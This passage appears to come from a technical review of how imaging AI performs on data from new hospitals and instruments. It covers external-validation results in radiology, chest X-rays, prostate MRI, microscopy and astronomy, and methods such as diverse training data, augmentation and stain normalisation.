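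*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent but much smaller review, covering CT and MRI studies published between January 2022 and June 2025. Of 318 abstracts screened, 211 were excluded because the study had no external test, and the final review included six studies. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03, but only four of the six studies gave an AUROC for both the internal and external tests, and one of those four pairs looks like a misreading. The review lists prostate software as falling from 0.95 to 0.91, but in the original study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), 0.91 is the software's AUROC and 0.95 is the radiologists'. Without that pair, the median fall is about 0.02.

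Suleman and colleagues also conclude that specificity falls more than AUROC, with drops of up to 24 percentage points. That figure comes from one network that detects neck fractures, whose specificity was 94% in its internal test and 70% in older trauma patients. Specificity rose in two of the other studies.

### What the averages leave out

If moving to a new hospital made no difference, about half of external scores would still be lower than the internal ones by chance. The 81% in the review by Yu and colleagues should therefore be compared with 50%.

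Reporting the best-scoring of several models can also create an apparent drop without any distribution shift. Suppose a team compares ten models, each with a true AUROC of 0.85, on an internal test whose errors are independent across models and have a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the ten scores will average about 0.90. If the team reports that model, its AUROC will appear to fall by about 0.05 on average at the next hospital. Real models tested on the same patients have correlated errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but selection still biases the reported score upward.

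Publication bias probably works the other way, making the drops look smaller, because a group whose model fails badly elsewhere may never write it up or may leave out the external test. Kelly and colleagues suspect this bias because so many studies reported high scores both internally and externally. The 77 comparable studies are also only 14% of the ones they reviewed, and nobody knows how the other 458 models would have done. These biases don't cancel in any predictable way, so the reviews describe what researchers have published, and a hospital that uses an off-the-shelf model could see quite different results.

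The averages also mix the kinds of shift that earlier sections kept apart. Prevalence alone can change accuracy. A model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is right for 80% of patients if half of them have the disease, and for 72% if a tenth of them do. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but it does depend on which patients make up each class. In Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, the software had an AUROC of 0.813 across 600 men, but a significantly lower one for men on active surveillance, whose doctors are monitoring a known cancer instead of treating it. A hospital with many such patients could see a drop even if it used the developer's own scanner.

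### Chest X-rays from four archives

Losses were much larger in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), which trained seven network designs on each of four public archives and tested every network on all four. The archives were CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from a Spanish hospital. Rafferty and Rajan used only one X-ray view and matched the archives' labels to get six categories, such as pneumonia, enlarged heart and "no finding". This table shows their AUROCs averaged over the seven designs.

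| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The internal results average 0.88 and the external results 0.63, a drop of 0.25. By comparison, the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues lost 0.055 and 0.085 between two hospitals, one of which was the source of ChestX-ray14.

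Differences between hospitals probably do not explain the whole gap. Several of the averages are close to chance, although the categories include conditions that are often easy to see, such as fluid around the lungs. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR averaged 0.52 on CheXpert, even though the same software produced the labels for both datasets. A mismatch in how the image files were prepared seems at least as likely a cause as a difference between Boston and Stanford. If so, the result is still a warning, because a hospital's own image pipeline could introduce the same mismatch.

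The labels are another possible cause. Software extracted most of them from written reports, using different rules for different archives, and two radiologists who reviewed a sample from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert often disagreed with the labels. Some categories also have very few images. PadChest had only 48 images of a collapsed lung after the researchers prepared the data. A test set containing a tenth of the data would hold about five of them, yet that category counts for a sixth of the average score.

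Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of archives matters more than the network design. Some of their results support this well. For example, all seven designs trained on PadChest scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on ChestX-ray14. But among networks trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 scored 0.880 and the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.543. Each network was trained only once, so it is unclear whether this gap came from the design or from chance variation between training runs.

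That ResNet101 network scored higher on the Spanish archive, PadChest, than on its home archive (0.880 against 0.816). PadChest seems to be an easier test, because the same design scored 0.943 when it was both trained and tested there. The previous section recommends comparing networks on the same test set to isolate the effect of the change. On PadChest, the network trained elsewhere scored 0.063 lower than the one trained on PadChest.

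The drops were largest with fixed cutoffs, which the researchers chose on the training archive and applied unchanged elsewhere. A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.76 on that archive. On MIMIC-CXR, these were 0.999 and 0.001, so it flagged practically every image for every category. Its AUROC there was 0.664, so its scores still contained some information about disease.

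### Brain MRI and visible contrast

*The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) compared outside cohorts that resembled the training data with ones that did not. The study used 3,117 brain scans from dementia research cohorts and memory clinics. A neuroradiologist had used a standard scale to rate shrinkage of the inner temporal lobe, which Alzheimer's disease affects early. The researchers trained several versions of one network on different subsets of the scans to predict these ratings.

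The network generalised well to outside cohorts whose scanning protocols resembled those in its training data, but did substantially worse in clinical cohorts where the contrast between tissues was visibly different. This fits the earlier point that rescaling a whole image cannot undo a change in tissue contrast. The scans were all rated on one scale, so a change in labelling is a less likely explanation than in the chest X-ray study, but the clinics' patients may have differed from the research volunteers.

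They advise testing on more than one outside cohort. A developer who had tested only on a cohort with a familiar protocol would have concluded that the network was robust.

### Prostate MRI and scan quality

The broadest recent test of a single system is SCARLET-1, published in *Radiology* in October 2026. The study's protocol, *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), describes a network trained on more than 18,000 examinations from 26 cities in 14 countries, using scanners from six vendors. The researchers tested it on patients from three clinical trials: PRIME, which covered 18 cities in 11 countries, and two screening trials, one in Stockholm and one in and around London.

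*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.86 for PRIME, 0.89 for Stockholm and 0.84 for London. The AI system met the study's preset standard for interchangeability with an average radiologist. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the AUROC fell from 0.88 on the best-quality scans to 0.78 on degraded ones. Age, ethnicity, the cancer's location and baseline risk changed it by only about 0.02.

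According to Yesil, performance also varied widely between hospitals, with an AUROC below 0.80 at 28% of the 25 sites and 0.90 or more at 32%. Much of this spread could be chance. PRIME contributed 476 patients, or about 26 per city. If every site had 26 patients, ten of them with cancer, and a true AUROC of 0.86, the standard error at each site would be about 0.08. About 23% of sites would then fall below 0.80 and 31% would reach 0.90 by chance alone. If most of the 25 sites are this small, a hospital can learn very little from the spread. The comparison by scan quality pools patients across sites and should be more reliable.

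Other studies support the link with quality. Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, studied patients scanned first elsewhere and then at the researchers' own hospital, which largely controls for differences between patients. On the outside scans, the odds that the network detected a lesion were about 1.5 times higher for each step up in the quality of the diffusion images, which show how freely water moves through tissue. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in August 2026 on a similar effect within a single centre. In that study of nearly 12,500 examinations, a network's AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.99 as the researchers raised the minimum image quality.

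Low image quality is a different problem from an unfamiliar appearance. A blurred or noisy scan may lack the information needed for a diagnosis, in which case even a network trained on local images would do badly. Human readers seem to face the same limit. *Prostate imaging scoring systems* cites a study of 246 patients in which diagnosis from the best scans had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.66 for poorer ones. Part of the 0.10 gap in SCARLET-1 therefore comes from the difficulty of the test set rather than the mismatch with the training data, and retraining would not recover that part, though better scans might.

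The choice of cutoff had opposite effects on unnecessary biopsies in the two screening trials. Hall describes a strict cutoff with a sensitivity of 73–76% and a specificity of 88–90%. Compared with radiologists, the system found about 26% more high-grade cancers in Stockholm but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found a similar number of significant cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. If the sensitivity and specificity ranges cover both trials, the network performed about the same in each, and much of the contrast comes from how cautious the local radiologists were. A hospital would need to know how cautious its own radiologists are to predict the system's effect.

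The reference standard for all these figures is incomplete. Men with a negative MRI often have no biopsy, so Saha and colleagues had no tissue diagnosis or follow-up for about 33% of the PRIME patients, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London. For these patients, the reference diagnosis was the agreement of at least two expert radiologists, so cancers that both the radiologists and the network missed would count as correct results. The protocol also excluded scans that showed only part of the prostate or lacked a required sequence, so images may be worse in routine use than in the study.

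A network can perform well on pooled external tests but poorly on data from one source. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes a network with an AUROC of 0.93 on pooled external tests and 0.92 in 1,978 consecutive examinations after deployment, but 0.83 on a public collection from The Cancer Imaging Archive. The paper presents this as evidence that performance generalised, but the drop of 0.10 from the pooled result would count as substantial in the review by Yu and colleagues.

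### Cells, nanoparticles and galaxies

Scientific imaging has no equivalent of the radiology reviews, and its studies use too many different performance measures for their results to be averaged. But some of them separate the effect of changing the instrument from the effect of changing the object being imaged more cleanly than hospital studies can.

In light microscopy, large drops occur when a network has been trained on only one kind of image. The detectors of dividing cells described earlier lost more than half their F1 score on an unfamiliar slide scanner. For cell segmentation, Stringer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cellpose*, trained networks on similar-looking fluorescence images and tested them on a varied collection that included other microscopes and cell types. The networks did well on new images of the familiar kind but poorly on the varied collection. Because both the cells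 and the optics changed, the comparison does not show how much of the drop was due to the microscope.

Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2024) changed these factors separately in electron microscopy. In *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Neural Network Analysis of High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy Datasets*, they trained networks to outline nanoparticles, metal or semiconductor grains a few billionths of a metre across. They collected sets of images that differed in magnification, electron dose, particle size or particle material, then trained on one set and tested on the others. The networks were not robust to changes in the microscope's settings, but they did generalise across some changes in the sample. This sensitivity to settings is plausible for images at atomic resolution, since magnification changes the spacing of the atomic pattern in pixels and dose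 changes how noisy the image is.

Domínguez Sánchez, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer learning for galaxy morphology from one survey to another*, trained networks to classify the shapes of galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which used a 2.5-metre telescope in New Mexico. They then tested the networks on about 5,000 Dark Energy Survey galaxies at similar distances, photographed with a 4-metre telescope in Chile. Overall accuracy was about 90%, but the networks missed many galaxies of the types they were meant to find, and many of those they did select were wrong. When most objects belong to one class, accuracy can stay high even if a network does badly on the rarer classes. Networks given some further training on the new survey reached more than 95%, so the images allowed higher accuracy than the original networks achieved.

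The change from simulated to real images can be more severe and harder to interpret. In *Identifying galaxy mergers in observations and simulations with deep learning*, Pearson, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to detect whether a galaxy was merging with another. They trained one on Sloan images and the other on galaxies from the EAGLE computer simulation, which they had processed to look like Sloan images.

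| | Sloan test set | Simulated test set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Sloan | 91.5% | 53.0% |
| Trained on simulation | 64.6% | 65.2% |

The simulation-trained network looks almost perfectly robust, losing only 0.6 points when tested on real images instead of simulated ones, while the network trained on real images loses 38.5 points when tested on simulated ones. But on real images, the simulation-trained network scores 26.9 points lower than the network trained on them. The mismatch between training and test images lowers scores by about 20 points on average, whether the comparison is within each network or within each test set.

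Differences between the images explain only part of that drop, because the two datasets also define a merger differently. People labelled the Sloan galaxies by eye, so the mergers in that set are the conspicuous ones. The simulation's labels come from its record of which galaxies merged, and many of these show no obvious sign of merging. This is annotation shift, and making the simulated images more realistic would not remove it.

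### Where performance held

Some models lost little or no performance. The prostate software in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* reached an AUROC of at least 0.83 at each of six British sites, regardless of the scanner's age or field strength. Suleman and colleagues list a network that classified bone metastases on CT with 92.3% accuracy internally and 91.1% externally, and another that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and normal lungs with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90. The brain network of Mårtensson and colleagues also lost little performance, provided that the protocol was similar to those in its training data.

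In most of these cases the new images probably resembled the training images, either because the outside site used a protocol like the developer's or because the training data already included several sites. For the CT networks, the fixed scale of pixel values may also have helped. Work on cell segmentation supports the explanation based on varied training data. When Stringer and colleagues trained one network on their whole varied collection, it did as well on the narrow set of fluorescence images as a network trained only on that set. Conrad and Narayan (2023) had a similar result in electron microscopy (*Instance segmentation of mitochondria in electron microscopy images with a generalist deep learning model trained on a diverse dataset*). They labelled about 135,000 mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, in images from many sources, and their network performed well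 on image volumes it had never seen.

This explanation comes from looking at the successes afterwards, and it has exceptions. Across 86 algorithms, Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted the size of the drop. SCARLET-1 had one of the most varied training sets in radiology, and its network still lost 0.10 on degraded scans.

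## Widening the training data

Most of the models that kept their performance at new sites were trained on varied images, but they also differed from the rest in many other ways. Experiments that deliberately change the training data are better evidence of its effect.

### More images or more sites

Adding images from the same places soon adds little to accuracy at new ones. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) describes a network that identifies animals in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, each with its own background and lighting. The researchers kept ten training locations and varied the number of images from each. Accuracy at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. It was also stable whether the training set covered one location or ten, though ten may be too few to represent the variety of places.

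*Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022) covers a much wider range. The researchers first used all 70 training datasets and increased the number of scans per dataset from 1 to 15, which improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They then kept 15 scans per dataset and increased the number of datasets from 1 to 70, and the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets shrank until it disappeared. However, the total number of scans also grew, from 15 to about 1,050, so diversity may not fully explain this result.

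A cleaner test varies the number of sites while keeping the number of training subjects fixed. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), on tracing nerve-fibre bundles in the brain, compares training on 20 people from one site with training on 20 people from six. Training on six sites instead of one raised the Dice score from 0.631 to 0.649 for test subjects from the other five sites, but it raised the score about as much for subjects from the first site, from 0.620 to 0.637. The one-site network had scored no worse at the other sites than at its own, so there was no cross-site drop for the extra sites to reduce.

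More sites did help in studies where the conditions clearly differed. In the brain MRI study with visibly different tissue contrasts, Mårtensson and colleagues found that training on a wider range of scanners and protocols improved performance on out-of-distribution scans. In chest X-rays, *A Strong Baseline for Domain Adaptation and Generalization in Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that a network trained on five archives outperformed networks trained on any single one of them on all five unseen test sets. One of those test sets came from Canada and three from China. The five-archive network also did about as well on each training archive as a network trained on that archive alone. Here too, the combined training set was larger as well as more varied.

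Not all of the extra images need labels. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes networks pretrained on unlabelled X-rays from two archives. A pneumonia classifier was then trained on labelled images from a single site. Pretraining on several sites raised the AUROC at a held-out archive by about 0.095.

### A few slides from many laboratories

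The sarcoma study by Chai and colleagues suggests that a modest number of outside images can be enough to raise accuracy. Adding the 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection enlarged the original training set of 835 by only 14%, but it significantly raised accuracy for four of the seven networks (ResNet50 and the pathology networks Path Foundation, UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5). Accuracy also improved for the two diagnoses that had been hardest to classify, nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma.

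The gains for the other three networks, Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, were not significant. Virchow and TITAN were already the most accurate on outside slides, so they had less to gain. The statistical test may also have missed real improvements because it treated the results before and after the addition as coming from separate sets of slides. Both came from the same 813 slides, so a paired test would have been more sensitive.

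Chai and colleagues did not train a comparison network with 121 extra slides from the original hospital, so the experiment does not strictly separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. Still, it seems unlikely that 14% more slides from that hospital would have helped as much.

### Every class at every site

Adding data from a new site can make a model worse if the site supplies only one class. For example, if a specialist centre supplies all the diseased scans and no healthy ones, the model can separate the training classes perfectly by recognising the scanner instead of the disease.

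If every class appears at every site, the developer can correct unequal proportions by giving each training image from site $d$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w_{d,y} = \frac{P(d)\,P(y)}{P(d,y)}.$$

In the earlier example, 500 of hospital A's 1,000 patients had the disease, compared with only 50 of hospital B's 1,000. The formula gives B's diseased patients a weight of 5.5 each and A's a weight of 0.55. The weighted disease rate is then 27.5% at both hospitals, so knowing the hospital no longer helps to predict the disease. However, training becomes noisier because B's 50 diseased patients now count as much as A's 500. If B had no diseased patients at all, the denominator would be zero and no weight could make up for their absence.

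It is better to avoid the problem when collecting the images. For the first MIDOG challenge, the dividing-cell competition, the organisers took 300 breast cancer cases from one hospital and assigned them to scanners at random, so the choice of scanner had no systematic link with the tumour (*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images*). Hospitals cannot assign patients at random, but a developer can ask each hospital for both diseased and healthy cases from the same machines and period.

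### Training without pooling the images

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending their images to a developer. Federated learning is a way to train on them anyway. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the network. The hospital trains it briefly on its own images and returns only the changed weights, $\theta_k$. The server averages them,

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k,$$

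where $n_k$ is the number of images at hospital $k$ and $n$ is the total, and sends the result back for another round.

Federated training aims to approximate a network trained on pooled images, so the chest X-ray result above suggests how much it could help at unseen sites. That evidence is indirect, because the images in that study were all in one place. When hospitals' images differ a lot, their copies of the network can diverge between rounds, and the average may be worse than a network trained on the pooled data. A hospital with 90% of the images also contributes 90% of the average, which can outweigh the variety that the others were meant to add. Every site also still needs examples of every class, since a hospital with only healthy patients would train its copy to call everyone healthy. A developer should therefore test the final network at a hospital outside the federation.

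### Augmentation

Augmentation creates variety by changing the training images at random while keeping their labels. The changes are new each time an image comes up in training, so the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. For a stained slide, the steps might be:

1. Rotate or mirror the tile and rescale it slightly, to cover differences in pixel size between scanners.
2. Change the amount of each dye separately.
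3. Change the overall brightness and contrast.
4. Blur the tile by a random amount, or shrink it and enlarge it again to lower the resolution.
5. Add random noise, then compress the file.

The order roughly follows the way a real image is made. Blurring after adding noise, for example, would smooth the noise away.

The second step uses colour unmixing (the next section gives the mathematics) to estimate how much haematoxylin, $i_H$, and eosin, $i_E$, each pixel contains. In its simplest form, the software then multiplies each amount by its own random factor,

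$$i_H' = (1 + a_H)\,i_H, \qquad i_E' = (1 + a_E)\,i_E,$$

with $a_H$ and $a_E$ drawn between $-s$ and $s$, and rebuilds the colours. In the earlier example, a nucleus let through 50% of red light in a 4 µm section and 42% in a 5 µm one. With $s = 0.2$, altering the 4 µm section gives values between 44% and 57%, so the thicker section lies just outside the range.

The range should be wider than the variation a developer has measured, because a new laboratory may differ from the average more than any known one does. For example, if the known laboratories differ from the average by up to 15% in haematoxylin, $s$ might be 0.3.

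Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) ran the classic test of stain augmentation in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained small networks on slides from one Dutch hospital for four tasks, such as finding cancer in lymph nodes, and tested them on nine sets of slides with unfamiliar staining. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the nine sets.

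| Random changes during training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rotation and mirroring | 0.67 |
| The same, plus shape, blur, noise, brightness and contrast | 0.72 |
| All of these, plus dye amounts by up to 5% | 0.95 |
| All of these, plus dye amounts by up to 20% | 0.94 |

Randomly changing hue and saturation worked about as well as changing the dyes. Weaker dye changes did no worse than stronger ones, perhaps because the random brightness changes already covered differences in overall darkness.

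The gain would probably be smaller for a network that starts with more varied data than the lymph-node network, which learned from only four slides. *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021), on heart MRI, reports that increasing the number of training centres from one to four improved performance at new centres when no augmentation was used, but brought no further gain when it was.

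The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compares 28 training methods on distinguishing dividing cells from look-alikes in several tumour types, holding out each type in turn. Stain augmentation performed best, ahead of more elaborate methods.

These results come from networks whose weights could all change during training. When only a final classifier is trained on fixed embeddings, augmentation can train the classifier to handle altered embeddings, but it cannot make the embeddings more stable. Chai and colleagues note that methods for augmenting embeddings directly are still scarce.

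### Training on scans of random contrast

Domain randomisation is an extreme form of augmentation that makes the training images deliberately unrealistic. *SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a network on synthetic images alone. The network outlines brain structures in real scans of almost any contrast.

The program starts with a label map, a 3D grid in which each small cube, or voxel, carries the name of its tissue. It rotates, stretches and bends the map at random. It then draws an average brightness $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$ for each tissue $k$, and fills in every voxel $v$ from a bell curve for its tissue $L(v)$:

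$$\mu_k \sim U(0, 255), \qquad \sigma_k \sim U(0, 35), \qquad G(v) \sim N\bigl(\mu_{L(v)},\, \sigma_{L(v)}^2\bigr).$$

White matter may be brighter than grey matter in one image and darker in the next. The program multiplies the image by a smooth random pattern, similar to the shading from a receiving coil, and changes the brightness scale nonlinearly. It then blurs and resamples the image to imitate thick, widely spaced slices. The network is trained to recover the deformed label map, which is exactly correct because the image was made from it.

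Billot and colleagues used 1,020 label maps, only 20 of them drawn by people and the other 1,000 by software. They compared SynthSeg with three other methods: an ordinary network trained on real T1-weighted scans; SIFA, which adapts a network using unlabelled images of the new kind; and SAMSEG, an older statistical program. The table gives the average Dice scores.

| Method | T1, from the training dataset | T1, seven other datasets | T2 | FLAIR | CT |
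|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.91 | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| SIFA | – | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| SAMSEG | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| SynthSeg | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg's advantage is clearest on FLAIR and CT, though the CT test had only six scans. Small differences at the top of the table mean less, because software produced the reference outlines for most of the datasets, and the researchers treat all scores above 0.85 against those outlines as equally good.

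Retraining the network for each kind of scan, on more realistic synthetic images that imitated that scan's contrast and resolution, lowered Dice by 0.026 on average. Narrowing the random brightness range slightly made almost no difference, but narrowing it a lot lowered Dice by 0.021. These results support making the random range wider than the range expected in practice.

Training data with random contrast still needs varied anatomy. On most test sets, Dice scores levelled off after about five training label maps, but the full collection, which included older people and people with dementia, raised Dice scores by about 0.02 on scans of similar patients. The gain was 0.047 for the 30 test subjects with the largest fluid-filled spaces in the brain.

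### The MIDOG challenges

The MIDOG organisers widened the test conditions with each edition. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) covers the second edition, and *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) covers the third.

| Edition | New in the test | Test cases | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
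| 2021 | Two scanners absent from training | 80 | 0.748 |
| 2022 | New tumour types, a new laboratory and a new species (cats) | 100 | 0.764 |
| 2025 | Random and deliberately difficult parts of the slide | 122 | 0.740 |

The scores do not show progress or decline over time, because each test was different.

The 2021 winner augmented its training data by splitting each image into coarse patterns, which carry most of the colour, and fine ones, which carry the structure, then mixing coarse patterns between images. It also used unlabelled images from one of the test scanners. Its F1 was 0.793 on a familiar scanner, and 0.781 and 0.634 on the two new ones. A baseline with only standard augmentation reached 0.698 overall, 0.05 below the winner. The runner-up's team chose its models by holding out one scanner at a time (*Stain-Robust Mitotic Figure Detection for the Mitosis Domain Generalization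 Challenge*, 2021). This gave an estimate of 0.786, compared with a final score of 0.747. The estimate was probably a little optimistic because the team had also used the held-out scanners to choose its settings.

Two baselines from 2022 give some of the best evidence that varied training data helps. A detector trained only on human breast cancer scored 0.513, while a similar one trained on six tumour types scored 0.714. Nearly all the difference came from animal tumours. On four sets from a veterinary laboratory in Vienna, the first detector scored between 0.08 and 0.50 and the second between 0.66 and 0.77. The second was trained on other slides from that laboratory, but none from cats, and two of the four sets were cat tumours. The scanner alone cannot explain the first detector's low scores, because it scored 0.74 on human bladder tumours scanned with the same scanner model. The second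 detector was also trained with stain augmentation, which may explain some of the gain.

More data did not always help. The 2022 winner segmented candidate cells, checked them with a second network and combined several models. The team's F1 fell from 0.764 to 0.749 when it added another public dataset. The organisers suspect that the extra dataset was labelled by different rules. The difference is small enough to be chance, but labelling does limit these scores. Two of the organisers' own pathologists scored 0.736 and 0.700 against a reference that used an antibody stain to mark dividing cells.

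Earlier editions tested only areas that a pathologist had picked as rich in dividing cells. In 2025, the average F1 across teams was 0.735 in such areas, 0.638 in random ones and 0.479 in areas full of look-alikes, such as dying cells. The detectors found about two thirds of the dividing cells in all three kinds of area, but the share of detections that were wrong rose from about 20% in the hand-picked areas to 60% in the difficult ones. This is partly because the difficult areas contain fewer dividing cells. A detector that makes 20 false detections per area is right 80% of the time if it also finds 80 dividing cells, but half the time if it finds 20. It is also because look-alikes are rare in the areas that dominate most training sets.

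The 2025 winner combined three models. The organisers reran the entries that combined models, this time using one model at a time. Combining models had raised F1 by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 in the difficult areas. Test-time augmentation, which averages the predictions for several altered copies of a test image, added only 0.3 points.

### Where augmentation fails

Some random changes destroy the information that the label depends on. The antibody stain used to check the MIDOG labels turns dividing cells brown, so a hue change large enough to turn brown into blue would make the label wrong. With ordinary staining, more of the information is in the shapes. Tellez and colleagues described the results of removing colour altogether as mediocre, but the average AUROC with random brightness and contrast was still 0.94, only 0.01 below their best method. Random contrast also suits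 SynthSeg because the outline of a brain structure is the same in every kind of scan. It would work much less well for a disease visible only as an unusually bright patch. One practical check is to ask an expert to label some of the altered images, since the changes are too strong if the expert can no longer do it.

Augmentation can also cover the wrong kind of change. With random brightness and contrast but no colour changes, the lymph-node network of Tellez and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.177 on slides from Utrecht, so it usually ranked healthy tissue above cancer. Adding the weaker dye changes raised this to 0.968. Similarly, the blood-cell network DinoBloom tolerated simulated stain changes, but its performance collapsed on a different scanning system. Changing colour or sharpness also cannot make a healthy nucleus look convincingly like a dying cell, so the MIDOG detectors needed real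 examples of look-alikes.

Making a network more robust can somewhat reduce its accuracy on familiar images. In the study by Tellez and colleagues, stain augmentation lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average, and SynthSeg's Dice score was 0.03 lower than the ordinary network's. In the sarcoma study, three networks became slightly less accurate on the original hospital's slides after the outside slides were added to the training set. A laboratory that uses only its own scanner might prefer the specialised network, at least until it replaces the scanner or changes its stain.

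## Standardising images and features across instruments

A developer who cannot collect enough varied images can instead make images from different instruments, or the features computed from them, more alike. These methods are called harmonisation and range from calibrating a scanner to redrawing each image with a second network. Most match some statistic between sites, such as average brightness, so they can remove real differences between the sites' patients along with differences between the machines.

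### Calibration and intensity scaling

The safest correction uses a reference object, because it does not depend on patient samples. For a slide scanner, this can be a glass slide with patches of known colour. The laboratory scans it, and software fits a function that converts the recorded colours to the true ones, then applies that function to every later slide from the same scanner. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) tested a calibration slide in four laboratories, using 1,161 scanned slides and an AI system that grades prostate cancer. The system's probabilities became consistently better calibrated, and its grading improved significantly. Scanner calibration cannot correct differences in staining, which arise before scanning.

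Without a reference object, software has to estimate the correction from the patients' own images. Z-scoring, the simplest method, subtracts an image's mean brightness $\bar{x}$ and divides by its standard deviation $s$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}.$$

Z-scoring subtracts an image's mean from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any difference in gain and offset between scanners, but no other differences. For example, if one scanner records three pixels as 50, 100 and 150, and another doubles each value and adds 10, both images become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-Vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* found that linear scaling of this kind cannot correct the nonlinear differences between X-ray vendors' images.

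Histogram matching can undo any tone curve that keeps brighter pixels brighter. It replaces each brightness $x$ with $x' = Q_R(F(x))$, where $F(x)$ is the share of the image's pixels darker than $x$, and $Q_R(u)$ is the brightness below which a share $u$ of the reference image's pixels fall. The result has the reference's histogram whatever the image shows. In the earlier example, a scanner rendered tumour nuclei at about 90 and normal nuclei at about 130. Suppose half the nuclei in the reference are tumour nuclei, but only a quarter of the nuclei in a new slide are. Matching still moves the darkest half of the new slide's nuclei to about 90, so a third of its normal nuclei end up as dark as tumour nuclei.

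Histogram methods can still help on average. *Adaptive Normalization Enhances the Generalization of Deep Learning Model* compared three ways of preparing chest X-rays from four archives. A pipeline that cropped each image and standardised its histogram generally gave higher accuracy than z-scoring or stretching the values to a fixed range. The gain may have come from the cropping rather than the histogram step.

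### Stain normalisation

Stained slides allow a more specific correction, based on the colour unmixing introduced earlier. For each colour channel $c$, software converts the brightness $I_c$ to an optical density,

$$o_c = -\log_{10}\frac{I_c}{I_0},$$

where $I_0$ is the brightness of clear glass. A channel that lets through a tenth of the light has a density of 1. Each pixel is then roughly a weighted sum of the two dyes' colour vectors, $\mathbf{o} \approx i_H\mathbf{s}_H + i_E\mathbf{s}_E$, where the weights are the amounts of haematoxylin and eosin.

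The Macenko method, which Marc Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, estimates the two vectors from the slide itself:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and drop those with hardly any dye.
2. Find the plane through the origin that best fits the remaining points. With two dyes, nearly all points should lie close to it.
3. Measure each point's angle within the plane. The purest haematoxylin lies at one end of the range and the purest eosin at the other, so take the 1st and 99th percentiles as the two colour vectors.
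4. Solve for the amounts $i_H$ and $i_E$ at every pixel by least squares.
5. Rescale each dye's amounts so that their 99th percentile equals that of a reference slide.
6. Rebuild the image with the reference slide's colour vectors.

For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 101, 62 and 162, where clear glass is 255, has optical densities of 0.402, 0.614 and 0.197. If step 3 gives $\mathbf{s}_H = (0.65, 0.70, 0.29)$ and $\mathbf{s}_E = (0.07, 0.99, 0.11)$, least squares gives $i_H = 0.60$ and $i_E = 0.20$.

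If the 99th percentile of haematoxylin is 1.2 on this slide and 0.9 on the reference, $i_H$ becomes 0.45. If the figures for eosin are 0.5 and 0.75, $i_E$ becomes 0.30. With typical reference vectors, the new densities are

$$0.45\,(0.56, 0.72, 0.41) + 0.30\,(0.22, 0.80, 0.56) = (0.318, 0.564, 0.353),$$

which correspond to pixel values of 123, 70 and 113. The bluish purple has become a redder one.

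Steps 3 and 5 depend on what the slide contains. A tile without nuclei has no pure haematoxylin, so the method uses the bluest shade of pink instead. Estimating the vectors from tiles across the whole slide reduces this error. Many cancers have dark, crowded nuclei, so step 5 lightens a slide full of tumour more than a healthy one and removes some of the evidence of cancer. Using one scaling factor for all slides from the same laboratory and stain batch reduces this effect.

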